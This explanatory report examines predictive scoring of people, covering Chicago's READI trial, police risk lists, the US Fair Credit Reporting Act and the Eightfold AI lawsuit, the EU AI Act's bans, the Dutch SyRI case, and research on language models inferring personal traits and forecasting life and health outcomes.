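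The programme identified men at very high risk. The control group had 11.4 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men in 20 months, 54 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. About 15 per cent of the control group were arrested for a gun crime or reported being the victim of one within 18 months, so even in this group, around 85 in 100 would not have had the outcome that the algorithm predicted. READI's mistakes mainly cost money, about $46,000 per participant, and a man who did not need the job could turn it down.

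The effect on violence is less clear. The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was an index that averaged arrests for shootings and homicides, arrests for other serious violence, and being the victim of a shooting or homicide. The offer lowered the index by 0.029 standard deviations. Only 55 per cent of the men offered the programme started it, so the estimated effect on participants was 0.029 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.053 standard deviations. This change was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about one time in five if the programme had no effect.

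The three parts of the index moved in different directions. Participants had 64 per cent fewer arrests for shootings and homicides, but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for testing three outcomes (p = 0.15). Participants were victims of shootings and homicides 18 per cent less often and were arrested for other serious violence 13 per cent more often, but either difference could easily be chance.

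| How the man was referred | Share of offers taken up | Effect on the index for participants |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach worker | 78% | Fell by 0.13 standard deviations (p = 0.02) |
| Prison or jail | 60% | No significant change |
| Algorithm | 37% | No significant change |

The results for men referred by outreach workers were much stronger. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 per cent, and they were victims 45 per cent less often, although the second result was borderline (p = 0.06). The researchers had planned to compare the three referral routes before they saw the data, and the difference between the routes was statistically significant, so the finding is more credible than one from a subgroup picked out afterwards.

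These results do not show that the algorithm failed. Staff had more trouble locating the men it chose, so only 37 per cent started. Estimating the effect on those who started means dividing by that share, which multiplies the margin of error by about 2.7, compared with 1.3 for outreach referrals. The study could therefore have missed a real benefit. The improvement among outreach referrals also came almost entirely from the minority whom the algorithm rated as above-average risk for the study. This suggests that outreach workers could tell who was ready to change and that the algorithm helped identify who was in most danger. The researchers describe the breakdown by risk as exploratory because the groups were small.

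Bhatt and colleagues also weighted each crime by its cost to society. By that measure READI saved between $174,000 and $858,000 per participant, at least 3.8 times what it cost, and the result was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The estimate depends heavily on the fall in shooting arrests, because shootings and homicides cost society far more than other crimes. A city that puts a high value on preventing a death might reasonably fund the programme on this evidence, although the trial's main test found no clear effect. For most of the 20 months studied, the men could still hold the programme's jobs, so the trial provides little evidence about what happened afterwards.

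### The list, the institution and the action

Chicago allows a nearly direct comparison, because the police and READI both used police records there, partly in the same years, to find people likely to be involved in shootings. READI had a plan for each man before it looked for names, whereas the police had a list but no clear plan, and their officers increased surveillance.

READI's algorithm was probably better than the police's 2013 model, but a better list would not have solved the police's problem. Even with a perfect list, commanders without instructions for using it could have offered the people on it only more contact with officers.

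The action taken therefore explains a good deal, but it is hard to separate from the institution that took it. Chicago's police offered help through custom notifications, which also threatened harsher charges. Pasco's school deputies gave children clothes and also filed reports on them. READI's outreach workers had no power to arrest anyone and often already knew the men. The men they referred took up the offer twice as often as those the algorithm picked, and at a much higher rate than families took up Allegheny County's voluntary help. Nobody has tested what would happen if the police made READI's offer, or if a charity with no money for jobs received the police's list. In both Chicago and Pasco, the officers who offered help kept the power and the incentive to use enforcement instead, but this does not show that police can never run a supportive programme.

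The direction in which the data moved may also matter. READI gave records that the police already held to people who could offer a job, so the police learned little new. In Pasco, information went from teachers and child welfare workers to sheriff's deputies, who could then see children's grades and family troubles, which most police forces cannot. Pupils and parents have reason to be less open with a school if what they tell it can reach the sheriff, and pupils with the most trouble at home stand to be harmed most.

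In Pasco, American law mainly dealt with how deputies acted on the predictions. The European Union has banned some predictions that a person will commit a crime, but the federal court in Florida let the sheriff's written policies stand, and the settlement was based on what deputies did at four families' homes. Those families could sue because they had seen the deputies at the door. The 420 children on the school list had no similar sign that they were on it, unless a deputy told them why he was being friendly.

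## Consumer reports: a law since 1970 that asks who wants the file and why

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates companies that compile information about people and sell it to those who make decisions about them. If a lender, landlord or employer turns someone down because of a file it bought, it has to tell them so and name the company that supplied the file, a protection the children on Pasco's list did not have.

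Congress was worried about records of people's private lives as well as their unpaid debts. The Act's sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, described one company whose files on 45 million people covered drinking, adultery and general reputation, based largely on conversations with neighbours. The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a 2026 lawsuit over hiring software, includes this history.

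The Act defines a consumer report as any communication from a consumer reporting agency about a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life that someone uses, or expects to use, to decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or another listed purpose. A score can be a consumer report even if it has nothing to do with money. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information to supply reports to others.

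### From the order to the dispute

An agency may supply a report only for a purpose listed in the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*. The list includes credit, employment, insurance, some government licences and court orders. It also includes a looser purpose, a "legitimate business need" in a transaction that the person started. A landlord checking an applicant for a flat can rely on this one.

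A landlord who wants a report has to certify the purpose to the agency. The U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures* requires the agency to keep reasonable procedures to limit its reports to the purposes listed in the law, so it has to check that the customer really is a landlord. If the report leads the landlord to refuse the applicant, the landlord must tell the applicant about the report and the agency that supplied it, in an adverse action notice. The applicant can then see the file and dispute mistakes, and the agency has to investigate and correct them. Lenders must also notify people whom they accept on materially worse terms because of a report, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 15, §1681m*.

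Employers have stricter duties. They must tell the applicant about the report in a document that contains nothing else, and get written permission. Before rejecting anyone because of the report, they must give that person a copy of it and a description of their rights.

Agencies must also leave out most negative information more than seven years old, except criminal convictions. Parents in Allegheny County have no similar protection from old records that raise their scores.

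### A loan and a flat

Suppose 1,000 people who have just moved to a town apply to its bank for a loan, and 100 of them would default. The bank knows none of them. It earns $100 on each loan a borrower repays and loses $1,000 on each default, so it would lose $10,000 by lending to everyone, and it lends to nobody. A score then flags 200 applicants as high-risk, of whom 60 would default. The bank can now lend to the other 800, of whom only 40 would default, and earn $36,000.

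Until now, the town's landlords have rented to newcomers without any checks. They start buying the same score and refuse the same 200 people. The flag's precision is 30 per cent, so 140 of those people would have repaid a loan, and the score was never meant to predict whether they would pay rent. The score helps some newcomers get loans but keeps others out of flats, because without it the bank would have refused everyone and the landlords would have accepted everyone.

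The Act permits both uses. All 200 get a notice and a chance to correct their files, but this does little for the 140 whose forecasts were wrong, because their records may be accurate.

One provision does separate offers from refusals. If people have not applied for anything, lenders and insurers may obtain information about them without their consent only to make them a firm offer of credit or insurance. The lenders and insurers receive lists with little more than names and addresses. Anyone can opt out of these lists, for five years by calling a free phone line or indefinitely by signing a form. Allegheny County similarly promises to use its newborn scores only for offers, but it can change that policy itself, while lenders are bound by statute. However, an offer of an expensive credit card may not help the person who receives it, and people whom a lender leaves out never learn that it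 considered them.

### ChoicePoint's customers

The company ChoicePoint sold Social Security numbers, employment information and credit histories to more than 50,000 businesses. In 2005 it acknowledged that outsiders had compromised the records of more than 163,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, alleged that ChoicePoint had approved customers who lied about their credentials and gave commercial mail drops as business addresses. Some had used public fax machines to send applications for supposedly separate companies. ChoicePoint did not tighten its checks even after receiving subpoenas from law enforcement that alerted it to fraud going back to 2001.

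ChoicePoint settled with the FTC in January 2006 without admitting that it had broken the law. It paid a civil penalty of $10 million, the largest in the FTC's history at the time, and $5 million to compensate consumers. It also had to visit some customers' premises, audit how customers used its reports, and hire an independent auditor to examine its security every two years until 2026. The settlement followed a complaint from a privacy group, EPIC (2006), which warned that further steps were needed to stop breaches at data brokers. The FTC later acted against ChoicePoint over another breach, and recorded that the first breach had led to at least 800 cases of identity theft.

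The $15 million comes to about $92 for each person affected. Private lawsuits can cost a company more, because the Act lets people claim between $100 and $1,000 for each wilful violation without proving a financial loss. For 163,000 people, that would be between $16.3 million and $163 million.

The Supreme Court has limited who can sue. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people's files as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The court let people claim damages for the false alerts if the bureau had sent their files to a business. It ruled that the others could not sue over the alerts in federal court, because nobody outside the company had seen the error and so it had done them no concrete harm.

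ChoicePoint might have exposed the impostors among its customers by visiting their offices. It is harder to catch a genuine employer that buys reports for hiring and then uses one to look into an employee's private life. The Act lets a buyer give one general certification for all its orders, so the reporting agency may learn even less about each request than the NIH learns from a researcher's application.

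### Data brokers and the withdrawn rule

The same information can fall inside or outside the Act, because the definition of a consumer report depends on use. An estimate of someone's income is a consumer report if the seller expects a lender to judge an applicant by it, but usually not if the seller expects a shop to use it for advertising. Data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information, have used this distinction to argue that the Act does not cover them.

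In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which shares responsibility for the Act with the FTC, proposed a rule that would have treated many data brokers as consumer reporting agencies. Those brokers would have needed a permissible purpose for each sale and had to meet the Act's accuracy requirements. Rohit Chopra, the CFPB's director at the time, argued that the trade helped criminals and threatened national security, according to The Hill's *CFPB withdraws proposed rule cracking down on data brokers* (2025).

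Opponents said that the agency was rewriting the statute, which only Congress can do. American Banker's *CFPB kills proposal to rein in data brokers* reports that many companies use the identifying details at the top of a credit report, such as name and address, to verify customers and prevent fraud. That is a good reason to treat identity checks carefully, but not to exempt brokers whose data lenders use in deciding who gets a loan.

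The CFPB withdrew the proposal on 15 May 2025, under an acting director appointed by the new administration. Its notice, *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (CFPB, 2025), explains that the rule did not match how the agency currently read the Act, that it was revising this reading, and that commenters had questioned its legal authority for the rule. EPIC (2025) condemned the decision, saying that brokers endanger public officials and survivors of domestic violence. Any new rule would need a new proposal.

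### A score from 0 to 5 for job applicants

Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied to PayPal for two senior product jobs and did not get an interview for either. On 20 January 2026 she and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software PayPal uses to rank applicants. Eightfold has more than 100 customers, including Microsoft and Starbucks.

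According to the complaint, which draws on Eightfold's own publications, the software works in three steps. A language model first compares the applicant's profile with the job description. The software then calculates features such as how much the applicant's skills overlap with those required, how their job titles have progressed, and how closely they resemble people who have done the job well. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs combines these features into a "match score" from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5.

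Eightfold describes this as ranking people by "likelihood of success", but the outcomes it advertises for training include which candidates were interviewed, offered jobs or hired. A model trained on these partly learns what recruiters have preferred, just as Allegheny County's models partly learn what its officials have decided.

The plaintiffs say that the score is a consumer report, so Eightfold should have required employers to certify that they had told applicants about the report, had obtained their permission and would give them a copy before rejecting them. They allege that Eightfold did not require this, and that it also used social media profiles, location data and tracking of online activity. Eightfold denies the allegations and says that its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", according to the National Law Review. It also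 says that candidates can view their data and correct errors, according to HR Brew's *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026).

In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act does not apply to software that analyses information from applicants for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In a July brief, it called the Act a lasting solution "just to a different problem" (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). The case is now in federal court, and on 1 October Mills still described the question of whether the Act applies as open (*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, 2026).

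The strength of the claim depends on where the data came from. If Eightfold added outside information to a person's application, it acted much like a traditional background-check firm. If it scored only the application, the plaintiffs have to rely on the data that trained the model, which came from other people. In 2024 the CFPB said that collecting people's data to train a scoring algorithm could be enough to make a company a consumer reporting agency. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw. The withdrawal did not change the statute, which the court can interpret for itself. If the court rules that training data are enough, the Act would cover many hiring models. Otherwise, a vendor could avoid the Act by scoring only the application.

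TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle this question instead of courts applying decades-old law. The potential damages give that argument some force. If 100,000 applicants won, they could claim $10 million to $100 million under a law written by people who never imagined such software. But Congress wrote its definition of a consumer report broadly, and one speaker in the 1970 debate warned of people being reduced to "blips" in an "unthinking machine". In 2013, the FTC also told companies selling background checks through mobile apps that merely denying they were consumer reporting agencies was not enough to avoid the law.

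The applicants suing Eightfold need to show only that it skipped the required steps, not that its score is biased. Applicants suing Workday, another hiring-software company, do allege discrimination. In June 2026 a federal judge let their claims under California law proceed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The narrower claim against Eightfold should be easier to prove, but winning it would give applicants notices and copies, and employers that sent them could still reject people with low scores.

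### Where there is no seller

| Who scores the person | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A credit bureau or background-check firm, for a lender, landlord or employer | Yes |
| A data broker, for advertising | Usually not |
| A software company, for an employer that uses its hiring scores | Disputed in the Eightfold case |
| An employer or bank, from its own dealings with the person | No |

The Act is easier to enforce than most purpose tests because regulators can act against the companies that sell the files. One order against ChoicePoint changed how it checked all of its 50,000 customers. A person who receives a notice also knows that there is something to dispute, unlike a worker whose employer secretly consulted a genetic score. People can sue without waiting for an agency to agree with them, as Kistler and Bhaumik did eight months after the CFPB had withdrawn its guidance. State attorneys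 general can sue too, and recover up to $1,000 per violation.

The weak point is that the company that used the report has to send the notice. If it doesn't send one, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether anyone scored them. Kistler said it felt as if "an unseen force" was stopping employers from considering her fairly. Her one clue was that the web address of PayPal's application form included Eightfold's name, but another vendor could easily leave no trace.

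Companies that score people for their own use avoid most of these duties. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) explains that the Act exempts information from a firm's own "transactions or experiences" with a person. A bank that uses account history to predict which customers will default is therefore not producing a consumer report. A large employer could likewise train a hiring model on its own past applicants, and some may do so if Eightfold loses. Discrimination law would still apply, but a rejected applicant would get no notice or copy of the score, and would have no outside company to ask for one.

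## The EU AI Act: the same system allowed for safety and banned for managing staff

The Fair Credit Reporting Act does not cover an American employer that scores job applicants with its own model, but the European Union's AI Act would cover this practice. The AI Act applies to systems an organisation builds for itself as well as those it buys, and its requirements depend mainly on what people use the system for.

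The Act entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*. It bans the nine practices in the highest level. High-risk uses, such as filtering job applications or scoring borrowers, are lawful if the organisations involved meet a list of duties. For the third level, which includes chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act sets no rules for the fourth level, which covers all other uses.

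Three of the bans bear directly on predictions about people: those on reading emotions at work and in education, social scoring, and predicting someone's crimes from a profile. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to apply them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean.

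### Reading emotions at work and in education

The Act bans AI that infers the emotions of people at work or in education from biometric data, such as their faces, voices, posture or way of typing. The ban also protects job applicants and candidates for admission. It exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons.

The legislators imposed the ban because they doubted that the systems could reliably read emotions, which people express very differently across cultures and situations, and because workers and students are badly placed to object. This imbalance of power explains why a call centre may track its customers' anger but not its staff's, although the software is no more accurate for customers.

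| What the employer does | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A camera warns a driver who is nodding off | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
| A device detects high stress in someone operating a dangerous machine | Lawful under the safety exception, with high-risk duties |
| The same stress readings go into that worker's performance review | Unlawful |
| Call-centre software rates the mood of staff | Unlawful |
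| The same software helps staff train, and the personnel department never sees the results | Lawful if it has no effect on their jobs |
| The same software rates the mood of callers | Lawful, with high-risk duties |

The driver's camera does not need the safety exception, because the Act's preamble excludes pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion. If the camera also reported that the driver looked angry or bored, it would be inferring an emotion, and the company would need a safety reason to use it.

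The European Commission reads that exception narrowly. It covers threats to life and health but not theft or fraud, and the employer has to consider whether something less intrusive would work. General monitoring of stress does not qualify, nor does software that looks for burnout or depression, even if the employer wants to offer help. The ban blocks this supportive use because the employer offering the help also decides on pay and promotion.

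A supervisor could use a stress reading to stop a machine, and a manager could use the same reading to refuse a bonus. The rule works only if the company keeps the data from some of its managers, and workers would seldom know if it didn't. But unlike Allegheny County's promise to parents, the rule is law, and an employer that breaks it risks a fine.

The ban covers only biometric data, so an employer may not infer anger from how someone types, but the ban does not prevent inferring it from the words themselves. Software that scanned staff emails for resentment would still have to comply with data protection and employment law.

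### Social scoring

The ban on social scoring applies when an AI system evaluates people over time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what they did, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban covers companies as well as public bodies. It can apply even if one organisation calculates the score and another acts on it, provided the score plays a sufficiently important part in the decision.

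The ban does not cover lawful evaluation for a specific purpose using relevant data. A lender may score an applicant on income, expenses and debts, and a car insurer may charge more because a device in the car recorded speeding. But a life insurer may not raise a customer's premium using unrelated spending data from the customer's bank.

One of the guidelines' examples resembles child welfare scoring in Allegheny County. In it, a public agency scores families on parents' mental health, unemployment and behaviour in several other settings, and inspects those with high scores. The European Commission considers this unlawful if the agency takes children away even over minor lapses, such as missed doctor's appointments or traffic fines. An agency that removed children only when they were in serious danger would have a better defence, because its response might be proportionate. It would still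 have to show inspectors that its data were relevant, since the guidelines require the organisations that build and use a score to justify it.

The ban can also apply to scores used to help people. When there are fewer places in housing or a job programme than people who need them, giving some people priority because of their score partly excludes others, who have to wait longer. The Commission therefore thinks that favouring one group may count as unfavourable treatment of the rest.

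### Predicting a person's crimes from a profile

The Act bans AI that assesses a person's risk of committing a criminal offence based solely on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal data, or on personality traits and characteristics. Nationality, address, number of children, debts and type of car count as characteristics. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

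The European Commission gives an example that it thinks is likely to be unlawful. A police tool scores children partly on the risk levels of their siblings, friends and parents, and police then register the children, monitor them and refer them to youth services. The police lists in Pasco County and Chicago also drew on people's connections.

By contrast, if police already have evidence that two people used dark web chat groups to buy weapons, they may use AI to combine number-plate records with forecasts of where robberies will happen. Once there is a case against someone, a judge deciding whether to detain them before trial may even use a tool that considers their age group, income and employment, although police may not treat anyone as a suspect because of such facts alone.

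Base rates partly justify this line. Suppose a tool flags 60 per cent of the people who will commit a serious crime and 10 per cent of those who will not. Among 100,000 members of the public, 100 of whom will commit one, it flags 60 of them and 9,990 others, so 0.6 per cent of the people it flags will commit a serious crime. Among 1,000 accused people, 300 of whom will offend again, it flags 180 of them and 70 others, so 72 per cent of the people it flags will offend again. The tool is therefore far less likely to be wrong about the people it flags when there is already evidence against them, although that evidence does not remove any bias against poorer defendants.

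Because of the word "solely", a police force could add one more fact to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applied. The guidelines require the added fact to be real, substantial and meaningful, but in most cases the police would be the first to judge whether it is.

The ban does not cover police forecasts of which streets will have burglaries, unless the system then uses a street's score to profile the people who live there. It also does not cover predictions of administrative offences, such as petty traffic violations. Companies that profile customers to protect their own business are outside the ban too, unless the law gives them a policing task.

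### High-risk uses: the duties and the new dates

The high-risk list covers education, employment, public benefits, credit, life and health insurance, policing, migration and the courts. In education, it includes admission and assignment to institutions, according to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*.

The list treats some offers of help differently from decisions about who gets it. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a system that finds people who need preventive care is not high-risk as long as nobody uses its results to prioritise, exclude or otherwise affect access. A system that ranks people for a limited number of home-care hours is high-risk, as is one that flags benefit applications for fraud checks. Hello Baby in Allegheny County reserves its most intensive help for families with the highest scores, so a European version would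 probably count as prioritising. A credit score remains high-risk when the agency that produced it passes it to someone deciding on access to housing.

Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check the quality of their data and document how the system works. Deployers have to assign oversight to trained people who understand the system's limits and have the authority to overrule or stop it. Public bodies, and some private ones, must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using the system. Deployers must also generally tell people when such a system helps make a decision about them. A rejected job applicant would then know that software had scored the application, which Erin Kistler had to guess from a web address.

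None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Fines for breaking those bans |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material |
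| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit, education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A private organisation that is already using a system on 2 December 2027 will have to meet the duties only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. A bank that launches a credit model in November 2027 and doesn't change its design may never have to meet them, while a competitor that launches the same model in January 2028 must do so immediately. This gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid later redesigns, even ones that would make the model fairer. The bans apply to both old and new systems.

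### Purpose limitation and the Dutch welfare cases

The AI Act applies alongside EU data protection law, so a system that the Act permits can still be unlawful because of the data it uses. Under the purpose limitation principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes.

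An organisation decides whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one by considering how closely the two are related, what people would expect, how the reuse could affect them, and how sensitive the data are. A clinic that collects phone numbers to arrange appointments can use them to tell patients that it is closed, but not to help an insurer find customers. Data may be reused for an incompatible purpose with the person's consent, or under a law that is necessary and proportionate for an important public aim.

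A Dutch court examined the limits of such a law in 2020. System Risk Indication (SyRI) allowed municipalities, the tax authority and benefit agencies to pool up to 17 categories of records, including work, taxes, fines, housing, education and debts. A risk model searched the combined records for signs of benefit or tax fraud and flagged people for possible investigation. The government used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered to have serious problems. It did not publish the model or the indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

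Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but required the law to balance this fairly against privacy. It assessed that balance using data protection principles, including purpose limitation.

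The law failed mainly because nobody outside the government could check the system. Without seeing the model and its indicators, the court could not verify how SyRI reached its results or rule out discrimination against people in poor neighbourhoods. The law also did not require officials to tell people they had been flagged, so people could not easily defend themselves. The court declared the legislation non-binding, and the government did not appeal.

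Purpose limitation alone could not have stopped SyRI, because parliament had authorised the reuse of the records. The claimants won because Dutch courts can set aside a statute that conflicts with the Convention. Purpose limitation is better at stopping an official from obtaining another department's files than at stopping a legislature from authorising the transfer.

In a separate scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of families as childcare benefit fraudsters. In December 2021 the country's data protection authority fined it €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of applicants' nationality. In April 2022 the regulator fined it another €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist of about 270,000 people. That included €750,000 for not defining the list's purpose in advance. Both fines came after the harm, and the money went from one part of the state to another. The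 European Commission now uses a system very similar to the childcare one as an example of social scoring that fails both tests, because it relied on facts such as dual nationality and drove families into severe debt.

### Who enforces the bans

National market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, enforce the bans on AI systems. Anyone can complain to them, and they can also investigate on their own initiative. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether public bodies can be fined, and how much. Police forces and welfare agencies are the most likely users of crime prediction and fraud scores, so the largest fines may not apply to the organisations that two of these bans affect most.

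Every EU country had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, but the EU gave delays in setting up national supervision as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, explains the bans to companies, and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, publishes the Act's deadlines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

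No authority appears to have announced a fine under the Act for emotion recognition, social scoring or crime prediction. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026), the first test of the rules concerned AI laboratories rather than an employer, a school or a police force.

There may be no fines partly because the bans work. Some employers have probably dropped mood-tracking software, or never bought it, because the possible fine is far larger than any benefit. But a worker on a webcam may not know whether software is rating their face, and a benefit claimant cannot see a fraud score. The absence of fines, like the small number of genetic discrimination charges in the United States, therefore shows little about how common hidden breaches are.

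### Objections from companies and campaigners

Companies object that the Act is vague and expensive to follow. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that many considered the original August 2026 deadline unrealistic. The European standards organisations had not finished the technical standards meant to show developers how to comply, and guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft in July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

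The complaint about vagueness is partly justified. Terms such as "disproportionate" and "sufficiently important" leave a lot to judgement, and specialists disagree about borderline cases. For example, AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, lists tiredness among the things covered by the ban on emotion recognition, while the Act's preamble excludes fatigue. But an employer can usually avoid the difficult cases, for example by keeping training results from the personnel department or choosing a camera that detects only closing eyes. Under the guidelines, authorities should also interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

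Because of concerns about cost, legislators have already delayed companies' duties for hiring, credit and similar uses by 16 months. They describe the amendments as simplification that does not reduce protection. That is hard to accept for the period of the delay, because an applicant whom software rejects in 2027 will not have the safeguards that were due in August 2026 under the original law.

Campaigners have the opposite complaint, that the bans restrict the state too little. AlgorithmWatch points out that police may still use predictive systems based on "objective and verifiable facts", and may use facial recognition on recorded footage. The ban on reading emotions covers only work and education, so it does not prevent police from using AI lie detectors on suspects or border officials from using them on asylum seekers. The guidelines also leave room for AI that uses records of people's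 behaviour in refugee camps to help decide on resettlement, provided that the data are relevant and officials follow migration law.

If the imbalance of power is a reason to protect a call-centre worker, it is a stronger reason to protect someone whose answers to a border official may decide whether they can stay in the country. Defenders of the exceptions can reply that police and border authorities have public duties that employers do not, that emotion recognition is still classed as high-risk outside work and education, and that EU law separately prohibits police profiling that leads to discrimination.

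That reply will be stronger once the duties apply. A border authority that already uses such a system has until August 2030 to comply, unless it changes the design significantly after December 2027. The Act does not cover national security.

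## General-purpose AI: one model, many deployers, and the developer's terms of use

Whether EU law allows a prediction depends mainly on what people use the system for, and a general-purpose AI model has no fixed use. In the earlier cases, each score predicted one outcome and a known institution acted on it. The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT answers almost any request. An employee can ask it to polish a letter, and a manager can ask it to guess the employee's age, health and mood from the same letter. The manager needs only a subscription to do this, whereas Wisconsin needed the records of five cohorts of students to build its dropout model.

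The developers of these models forbid some of these requests in their terms of use. Those terms are often the only rules that apply before anyone acts on the answer.

### Inferring facts from what people write

In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether language models could infer eight facts about each of 520 Reddit users from their comments, including age, income, occupation and location. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85 per cent of the time and within three guesses about 95 per cent of the time. Small details were often enough for a correct guess. For example, a commuter who complained about waiting to make a "hook turn" probably lived in Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions turn right from the left-hand lane.

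The researchers checked the guesses against the conclusions of people who had read the same comments, and counted only facts of which those readers were fairly sure. The 85 per cent therefore applies to people whose comments already revealed these facts to a careful reader. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a review of this research, adds that most such studies use clean, selected text and a fixed list of traits. Real posts are messy, and many contain nothing about the traits someone wants to infer.

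The larger change is that the models worked about 240 times as fast as human readers, at about a hundredth of the cost. Suppose an analyst in Pasco County's sheriff's office needed an hour to read one pupil's posts. Reading the posts of all 30,000 pupils would take about 16 years of full-time work. A model 240 times as fast, running continuously, would finish in just over five days.

*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a later study, tested what a model can infer from the advertisements a person sees online. Google's Gemini put 41 per cent of people in the right age bracket, compared with 21 per cent for always guessing the most common one, and its average error was less than one bracket. Gemini probably recovered some of what advertisers had already worked out when they chose whom to show each ad. Income was hard to infer for both the model and human judges. Accuracy on employment has to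 be compared with a baseline, because always guessing "employed full-time" would have been right for about 57 per cent of people.

Photographs can also reveal where people have been. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) describes a craze in April 2025 for uploading pictures of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT, which often named the place correctly.

*Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) trained simple classifiers on Reddit comments and found clear signals of age and gender, but subtler, more context-dependent signals of personality. Chatbot conversations may reveal more than forum posts. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research that inferred the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, from people's chats, and other work in which such leaks accumulated over repeated conversations. According to *Beyond PII*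 (2025), a chatbot's humanlike manner makes people more likely to reveal things they didn't intend to.

People can do little to prevent this by editing what they write. *Beyond PII* found that software that removes names and cities is not very effective, because a landmark can still reveal the city.

### Forecasting what will happen to someone

Text can contain traces of its writer's age and city because these are already facts when the person writes. Insurers and police forces usually want to predict future events, which is much harder.

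The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. They gave 160 research teams data on 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 pieces of information collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The best models explained about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and hardship, and about 5 per cent for the other four outcomes. A simple model using only four facts about each family did almost as well.

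Newer work has not changed this picture much. The 2026 study that cast doubt on lists like Pasco's covered hundreds of life outcomes, and its models performed poorly too. One likely reason is that the events that matter most, such as a parent's illness or a lost job, often happen after the data end or the survey never records them, so a more powerful model would lack that information too.

Health is more predictable, because age and past illness raise the risk of new illness. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adapts the design of GPT-2, an early language model that predicts the next word in a sequence. The resulting model, Delphi-2M, uses a person's diagnoses and the age at each, along with sex, body mass, smoking and drinking, to estimate which of more than 1,000 diseases will come next and how soon. The researchers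 trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank and tested it unchanged on data from 1.93 million Danes.

They measured accuracy with a statistic called AUC. If one person goes on to develop a disease and another of similar age does not, AUC is the probability that the model gave the first person the higher risk. Guessing would score 0.5. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 among British participants left out of its training, and 0.70 for forecasts ten years ahead. It did about as well as the risk scores doctors already use for heart disease and dementia, but for diabetes it did worse than a single blood test.

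Its forecasts for individuals are still mostly wrong. When the researchers simulated people's futures from the age of 60, 17 per cent of the simulated diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12 to 13 per cent for predictions based on age and sex alone. After 20 years, fewer than 14 per cent were correct.

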